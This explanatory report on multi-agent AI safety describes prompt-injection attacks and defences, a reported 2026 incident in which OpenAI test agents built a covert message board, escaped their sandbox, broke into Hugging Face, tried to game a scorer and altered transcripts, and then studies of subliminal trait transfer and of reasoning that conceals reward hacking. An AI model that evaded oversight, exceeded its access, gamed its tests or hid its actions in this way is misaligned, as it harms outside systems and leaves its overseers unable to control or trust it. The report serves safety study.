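The most specific written warning to the agents reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running each agent in a temporary sandbox, which prevented it from changing its permanent settings, reduced the rate to zero. Blocking only the harmful command left some agents as "asymptomatic carriers", which did no damage themselves but could still pass the instructions on.

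### Separating judgement from authorisation

A firm may not be able to stop every agent from being fooled, but it can limit what a fooled agent is able to do. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this approach on a pipeline with four roles:

- The Supervisor, an ordinary program, passed each task to the other three in a fixed order.
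- The Researcher retrieved information and summarised it.
- The Validator decided whether to approve the task.
- The Executor carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

The Researcher and the Validator ran on the same language model. The pipeline processed 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times under each condition.

To authorise an action, the Executor required a token, a signed approval valid for one task and one use. It also ran a policy check, which compared the proposed action and the data involved with a set of permissions. The policy check disregarded the Validator's output and did not read the retrieved documents.

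One attack imitated poisoned memory, in which an attacker corrupts the information the agents share. Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything, and gave it the secret key needed to sign valid tokens. In the other attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the real Validator had to judge the Researcher's summary.

| Attack | Authorisation check | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
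|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | On | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval, with a filter before the Validator | On | 0% | 7.4% |

With poisoned memory, the pipeline carried out every unsafe task when the authorisation check was off and none when it was on. The Validator was equally compromised in both cases, so testing it alone would have shown a complete failure and missed this difference. With the check on, testing only the final actions would have shown no problem. Safin and colleagues therefore reported both how often an attack got past the Validator and how often an unsafe action ran.

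The first of these rates was 100% by design, because the researchers had replaced the Validator, so it doesn't show how easily a real attacker could poison an agent's memory. AgentPoison, another laboratory experiment in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, provides some evidence on that. Attacks on three kinds of agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, even though fewer than 0.1% of the stored records were malicious.

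The forged approval didn't lead the Validator to approve anything unsafe, but it did make the Validator treat ordinary work as suspicious, and about half of the safe tasks failed as a result. An attacker could use this to disrupt a business without getting any harmful action approved.

Safin and colleagues reduced wrongful blocks from 49.1% to 7.4% by adding another model call, the Observer, which removed claims of prior approval before the Validator saw them. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the authorisation check stopped all the ones it approved.

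The researchers also tested the two parts of the check separately against an attacker with the signing key. The token alone stopped nothing because the attacker could sign a valid one, but the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. A signature proves who approved an action, but not that the action is allowed. Tokens should still help against attackers without the key, though the experiment did not test this.

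### Harmful actions that the rules permit

The result of zero unsafe actions is less surprising than it looks. Safin and colleagues took their first set of permissions from the same labels they used to grade the tasks, so the check was bound to block every unsafe task if the software worked. They then wrote a separate list of permitted actions without using the labels, and again no unsafe action ran. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the two agreed on all 60. A real firm's rules would probably fit its work less neatly.

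Repeating each task three times also adds little evidence about a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time, so the researchers effectively tested the policy on 24 unsafe tasks. They used one model and one framework, and tested the parts of the check separately in only one run of the tasks. The forged approval was conspicuous, and a subtler one might get past both the Observer and the Validator.

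A larger limitation is that an authorisation check can stop only what its rules forbid. The policy in this experiment was based on the type of action and the data it would affect, not on the reason for the action or its consequences.

In the invoice pipeline, a rule might allow payments of up to $10,000 to any account on file. This would stop the fraudster with the new bank account, but not a dishonest supplier already on file who hides an instruction to pay a $9,000 bill twice. The firm could add a rule that each invoice number may be paid only once, but the supplier could then send a second invoice for goods that nobody had ordered. Matching invoices to purchase orders would stop that, but would also block legitimate bills whenever an order is missing from the system.

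Each rule blocks one route of attack and needs someone to write and maintain it. Someone who knows that the goods never arrived could catch the false invoice without a rule, but sending every doubtful payment to a person would bring back approval fatigue. The check also depends on who can change its rules. If an agent can add a bank account to the approved list, an attacker can get the agent to add an account and then pay it.

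### Attacks in 2026

Attackers outside the laboratory are now writing text for agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. Established companies have tried similar methods. Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts that asked for local data, in order to combat abuse of its services, and promised in December to stop, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026).

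The clearest reported financial loss involved two agents on the social network X. In May 2026, a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a Morse code message and relay it to Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency. The message was an instruction to transfer tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, and Bankrbot carried it out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued the 3 billion tokens at $150,000–$200,000. The final loss is unclear because AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* states that linked funds were "later returned or converted".

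CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* found that a membership token had expanded the wallet's transfer permissions, and the attacker had reportedly sent that token. An outsider could therefore loosen the restriction that should have limited the damage.

The instruction travelled through public text on X, so people could see the output that led to the loss. But the money moved because Bankrbot treated Grok's words as an order, which didn't require a person to read them.

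An incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, is better documented but did less damage. Cline used a Claude model to sort problem reports about its software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection against this agent and exploited another weakness to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw.

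Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Cline confirmed the unauthorised release but said it contained no malicious code, and found no evidence that user data had been exposed. An attacker with the same access could have distributed malicious code.

An evaluator who ranked Cline's AI systems by how many people read their output would have started with the coding agent, which had millions of installations. The attack reportedly came through a much less prominent agent that sorted problem reports, and that agent's mistake affected people who had never seen anything it wrote.

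## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the messages agents wrote for each other

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. The agents organised the break-in through messages they wrote for each other, on a channel that OpenAI had not meant to create. No outsider had planted instructions for them, whereas attackers had done so at Cline and on X.

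OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into flawed software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents could all download software packages from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could leave text there for others. This turned more than a thousand separate runs into an unplanned multi-model pipeline.

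Unlike EchoLeak, this incident caused actual damage. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

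### Who saw what, and when

The messages began two months before the break-in. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. The table shows what happened next, according to OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
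|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the board | A team observed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, which went down | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
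| 7–8 July | Set up a new board and reached the internet again | Staff had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No sighting reported |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led responders to the agents and, a day later, to the link with Hugging Face |

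OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe.

The response on 5 July came closest to stopping the agents. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access and rebuilt the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders handling the response did not know about the board or what its messages meant, although one team had seen an agent use it in late May and responders had traced an alert to it about a week before the 5 July response.

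Wiping the first board deleted its messages, but the agents still tended to write them and had a new board one day after the evaluations restarted. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common during one of the training runs that produced this model.

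### What the messages changed

Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

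Some agents used messages to assign work to other agents. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents whose runs the researchers sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

Messages also redirected agents that were already busy. On 11 July, after agents posted a working way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

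A message could also lead an agent to drop its own objection. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure and that Hugging Face was outside its task. It paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. The agent that posted "GO" had no authority to approve anything. The first agent treated a claim from inside the system as permission, as also happened in the invoice fraud with the words "verified by finance".

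Nobody ran the same evaluation without a message board, so it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed. Agents that shared a model and were stuck on similar tasks might have reached the same idea separately. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack.

In some cases, though, the causal link is clear. One agent obtained a Hugging Face credential and posted it to the board. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models involved, then used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A test of the GPT-5.6 Sol agent alone would not have included the credential.

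### Why stuck agents used the board

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

This finding helps explain which agents used the board, but it doesn't show how the messages affected them. Agents that could solve their tasks had little reason to look for help, while those that couldn't kept searching. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the board. According to METR, many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were told to exploit could not be exploited.

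The finding also suggests that past results on a task are a better guide than readership to where problems might arise. OpenAI had these results for every task. If it had monitored only the agents working on the 198 unsolved tasks, it would have covered about a fifth of the tasks in the evaluation and nearly all of those discussed on the board. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a different incident might have started with different tasks.

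A mistake passed between agents helped drive the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and this claim spread on the board. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

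OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. The agents could ask only each other, but someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test could have recognised the mistake from a single message.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. But according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some of the clearest warnings were therefore in reasoning that no person or monitor was reading at the time.

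### Output that nobody was assigned to read

On one interpretation of the incident, the harm grew because nobody had the job of reading what the agents wrote. This fits the events of 8 to 13 July well. OpenAI's report mentions no one who looked at the new board before the break-in ended, and an outside company found the damage.

The agents posted 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or more than 500 an hour, which was too many for people to read themselves. At ten seconds each, one person would have needed about 194 hours to read them all, or nearly five working weeks. An automated monitor would have had to do most of the reading and pass the worst cases to staff.

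OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. It gave different reasons for leaving out different safeguards. It turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking because the test was meant to measure the most a model could do. That is a sound reason, since a model blocked from hacking will score badly however capable it is.

The reason for the missing monitors is weaker. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs. It considered these the riskiest because they combined advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But the ExploitGym agents also had advanced abilities and tools, and a monitor that only raises alerts would not have lowered their scores. It would have required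 extra computation, though, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the models it monitors.

OpenAI later tested what the missing safeguards might have done. It found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also ran its automatic reviewer of tool calls on some of the agents' runs, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI described these experiments as preliminary.

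OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the alert would have reached staff by 10 July at the latest.

That estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so the same incident is an easy test for them. The estimate also covers only whether staff would have received an alert, and staff had let the run continue after receiving one on 27 June.

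Even so, the incident refutes the strong version of the assumption about exposure. Hugging Face suffered harm from messages and tool calls that people had barely seen, if at all. Counting readers would also have been a poor way to decide which models to watch, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff used.

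OpenAI placed its monitors mainly according to what a model could reach, not how many people read its outputs. This is a more sensible criterion, but it still left a gap. The fullest safeguards protected products used by the public, so the amount of protection did roughly follow the size of the audience. However, the company removed some of that protection during tests for a separate reason.

### Signs that staff saw but did not recognise

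The other reading is that people saw signs of trouble but didn't understand them. The evidence comes from May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

The 27 June alert is the clearest example. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The responders had the facts and could have stopped the run, but they made the wrong decision. Having more people read the same messages might not have helped unless they judged them differently.

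The decision may have seemed reasonable at the time. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack software, so a hacking alert during the test is much weaker evidence of a problem than it would be on an ordinary office network. But these agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems instead of their assigned targets, and were cooperating when they should have been isolated.

Knowledge was also split among groups of staff. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in May. The June responders knew that agents were using the board to move through the network. The leaders who handled the July outage knew that agents had gained administrator access but did not know about the board. Someone who knew all three facts would have had a much stronger reason to keep the evaluations closed on 7 July.

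OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says "should have". OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings.

Each reading is right about a different part of the incident. The main failure before 7 July was that staff did not act on what they had seen, and after the new board appeared on 8 July, the main failure was that nobody was looking. The first failure made the second more dangerous because staff restarted the evaluations without knowing that the agents were likely to start communicating again.

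The readings also imply different remedies. If the problem was unread output, OpenAI needed more monitoring. If it was poor recognition, OpenAI needed rules for how staff must respond to certain behaviour, and a way to combine separate observations. More monitoring without such rules could have produced a second alert like the one on 27 June, followed by the same decision.

### Objections to the inquiry

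The case for the second reading depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. METR's inquiry addressed seven agreed questions about the models and their behaviour, and OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the May sighting, the earlier training runs and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. It included the 27 June alert, but the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and none of the seven questions covered why staff had let the run continue.

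OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. A commenter on LessWrong's page for the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to these "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that laws might have to require this access after serious incidents.

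METR defended the arrangement in part. It took no payment for the work, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It found OpenAI forthcoming, and the company invited the researchers back twice to give them more complete data. The researchers stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had not removed anything else important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it. But they acknowledged that in some drafting and redaction decisions they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

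The amount of data was another limitation. The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on AI agents to search them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found several cases where it had missed evidence.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

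Some questions remained open after both reports. In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted one critic who wanted to know whether a top-level agent knew its subagents were hacking. METR's findings suggest that the agents were not organized this way, since they began as separate runs and their coordinators emerged on the board. But Forlini noted that OpenAI's report did not include the agents' prompt, so outsiders could not check whether the instructions had encouraged them.

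### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model in late July. It later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the company's first pause in AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

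From August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. The monitors examine written reasoning, tool calls and the sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor identifying concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

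On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses that default, so a severe alert should stop a run unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. This addresses the failure to recognise warning signs more directly than additional monitoring does, but it applies only if the monitor rates the alert as severe.

Agents can do a lot in an hour, though. On 11 July, Hugging Face's internal data was first disclosed, and only 26 minutes later an agent posted the resulting credentials on the board. An alert at the moment of disclosure might have come too late to prevent that post. But the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters, and a pause after an hour would have prevented most of that expansion.

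On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. This is better evidence that the monitors work than OpenAI's estimate about July, because nobody had adjusted them to detect this event.

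The escape was detected, but OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack the environment to look for weaknesses, and they found ways to communicate across tasks that should have been isolated, the same kind of weakness that had led to the message board.

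OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system that the company presented in November. The system tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room fails. In some cases, OpenAI can act without waiting for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

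The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In June, the delay came before that decision. A faster switch would not have changed the response to the 27 June alert, because staff decided not to use the switch they had.

OpenAI also wants developers to document their safety measures before they continue training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes early guidelines for this, covering technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. Such documents could help combine what different teams have seen, if the teams report it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who believe that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

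### Incidents at other companies

Other developers soon disclosed that their own models had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three such cases, as Beijing Business Today (北京商报) also reports. An outside testing partner had misconfigured the network, so Claude models that should have been in a closed environment could reach the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

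Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Google followed in September, when The Indian Express reported that the Gemini model had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's cases mainly involve tool calls rather than messages between agents, but they show how easily a model's actions can go unnoticed. Someone who read a random 1% of the 141,000 runs would have had only about a 3% chance of reading any of the three in which a model reached a real system. The two affected companies also hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

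## Models that train and grade other models

The agents on OpenAI's message board influenced one another within minutes. When a developer uses one model's output to train another, the effect can take months to appear. The first model may write training examples for the second or grade its attempts. The public sees only the trained model, not the examples or the grades.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one.

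### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

In the basic experiment, the researchers tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. The student, another copy of the same starting model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal. Students named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

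Training on number lists might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model wrote them, so the experiment needs a comparison. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained some students on data from a teacher with a neutral prompt and others on data from teachers with a favourite animal. They found subliminal learning with eight further kinds of data, including lists of names, lists of minerals and summaries of news articles, though its strength varied a lot. With the news summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

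Nature Asia's summary of the original study notes as a limitation that favourite animals are simple traits. But Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment, a tendency towards behaviour that developers don't want, can pass to a student model in the same way.

The effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, such as GPT-4.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers observe it most consistently in such pairs. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the two share a starting model, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) towards the teacher's.

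A simplified calculation shows why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher. On a given input, this changes the model's output by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each part of the output changes with each weight. A student that takes a small step of size η to reduce its squared error changes its own weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between the two changes is

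*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the student had started from a different model, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to *d*, and the calculation would no longer hold.

### What a reader of the training data would see

A person who read every training example would see lists such as "412, 533, 654", each a good answer to the request. Cloud said in IBM Think's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the trait seems to travel through statistical fingerprints rather than the meaning of the text. Any evidence would therefore lie in how often certain numbers appear across thousands of lists, like the skewed share of male doctors in Rauh and colleagues' example.

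These experiments typically use about 10,000 examples. At ten seconds each, a person free to delete any of them could read them all in 28 hours and still find nothing suspicious. Egan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as well as a word filter to look for references to the animal, and the trait still passed to the student model. A statistical comparison with lists from a neutral copy of the teacher might reveal a difference, but not that it had to do with owls.

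### How dependable the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. In one of their experiments, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but only to 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect for dolphins, or with the model Llama 3.1.

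Their results replicate the original finding, and for more animals than the first study found in open models. They also show that the effect is fragile, which is compatible with the theorem. The theorem covers one tiny step, whereas real training takes many larger ones, and a student can move towards its teacher's weights without changing its answer to a particular question. But LoRA is widely used, so an effect confined to it would still matter. The study also doesn't settle what happens in OpenAI's own models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI hasn't published how its fine-tuning service works.

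*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models in which each student became the next teacher. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

### A defence that works without knowing the trait

Most defences require the developer to know which trait to remove, but a developer who knew that could simply test for it. Egan and colleagues devised a method that works without this knowledge. It relies on the teacher model leaving the same trait in every dataset it generates, while the skills taught vary between datasets.

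The developer trains a separate copy of the starting model on each of several datasets from one teacher and records how the weights change. For each direction of change, the method in effect divides the average by the variance. Suppose that three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill:

trait: 1.0 ÷ 0.0067 ≈ 150

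skill: 6.0 ÷ 10.7 ≈ 0.6

The average change is six times as large for the skill as for the trait, but dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out. The developer can then exaggerate the trait's direction to see what it does. When Egan and colleagues did so, the model started mentioning the hidden animal when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

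The experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters, rank-8 LoRA and traits that came from the same prompt in every dataset. The method might miss a trait that appears only in certain situations. It also always finds some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to check what the direction does.

### How graders steer training

A teacher supplies text to imitate, but a grader supplies only scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader, often another model, scores each one. The training software then calculates

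advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This calculation can magnify a small bias. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the grader gives 0.71 to the four that mention a goblin and 0.70 to the others. The average is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The training signal from that group then comes entirely from the 0.01 difference for mentioning a goblin. If differences in quality had also changed the scores by several tenths, mentioning a goblin would have affected the advantages much less.

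The number of grades matters too, because averaging tends to cancel out random errors but doesn't reduce a consistent bias. If single grades vary randomly by about 10 points, the random error in the average of a million grades is only about 0.01 points, so a bias of 0.1 points would be ten times as large.

The goblins come from a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. One reward signal was meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that signal gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model produced the scores, but a model grader that favored the same words would have had the same effect.

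The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. But during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it, although the reward applied only to answers with the prompt. Some model-written answers then became training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause.

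Reading the model's answers did help in this case. Users complained about its overfamiliar style, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for a check. This worked because mentions of goblins are easy to spot. Even so, the first check came in November 2025, and OpenAI did not retire the personality until March 2026. OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers and scores from training, which no user could see.

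### Graders that favour their own family

A grader may give its own answers high marks because they are good. *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 study of panels of model judges, reviews several attempts to separate judges' preference for their own model family from real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, controlled for quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

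Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favour text like their own. They also favoured answers from their own family of models by about the same amount, but that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it may overstate the preference for other models in the family.

Not every judge model favours its own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge preferred its own family with how often other judges preferred that family. The difference was +3.8% for Gemma and +2.6% for Llama, but −2.8% for Qwen, which preferred its own family less often than other judges did. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), however, nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed a preference for the related model.

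These studies measured grades but did not train student models on them. A developer that did would reward its student partly for resembling the grader. If the same grader then assessed the finished model, the resemblance would look like an improvement in quality.

### Traits that pass through scores alone

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a grader's scores can pass a hidden trait to a student model that never sees the grader's text. Small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The grader was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by its own probability of producing that list. Kim and Choi compared each run with a matching run whose grader preferred a different animal.

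In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student's preference shifted measurably towards its grader's animal. The shifts were small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by between 2% and 18%, and the animals that students named rarely changed. The difference between the two graders accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the scores. When Kim and Choi removed that part of the variation in two set-ups and kept the rest, the transfer disappeared.

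Twelve further set-ups used graders told to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In seven of them, the student's preference shifted measurably at some point in training, and in four of those seven the shift also showed in its answers. Six shifts remained at the end of training, two of them in the opposite direction to the grader's preference.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the animal preferences when the grader came from a different model family than the student. These graders' scores also contained traces of their favourite animals, but in lists that did not affect this student's preferences. Choosing a grader from another family may therefore reduce both hidden transfer and family preference, although the experiment used students with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

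### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also change how much a model's text reveals about its behaviour. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61% during the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

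Someone who judged the run by the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. Suppose that the model hacked 100 of every 1,000 solutions at the start and that the number of hacks rose in line with the signs:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Honest solutions | 900 | 874 |
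| Share of clean-looking solutions that are hacks | 1.2% | 5.0% |

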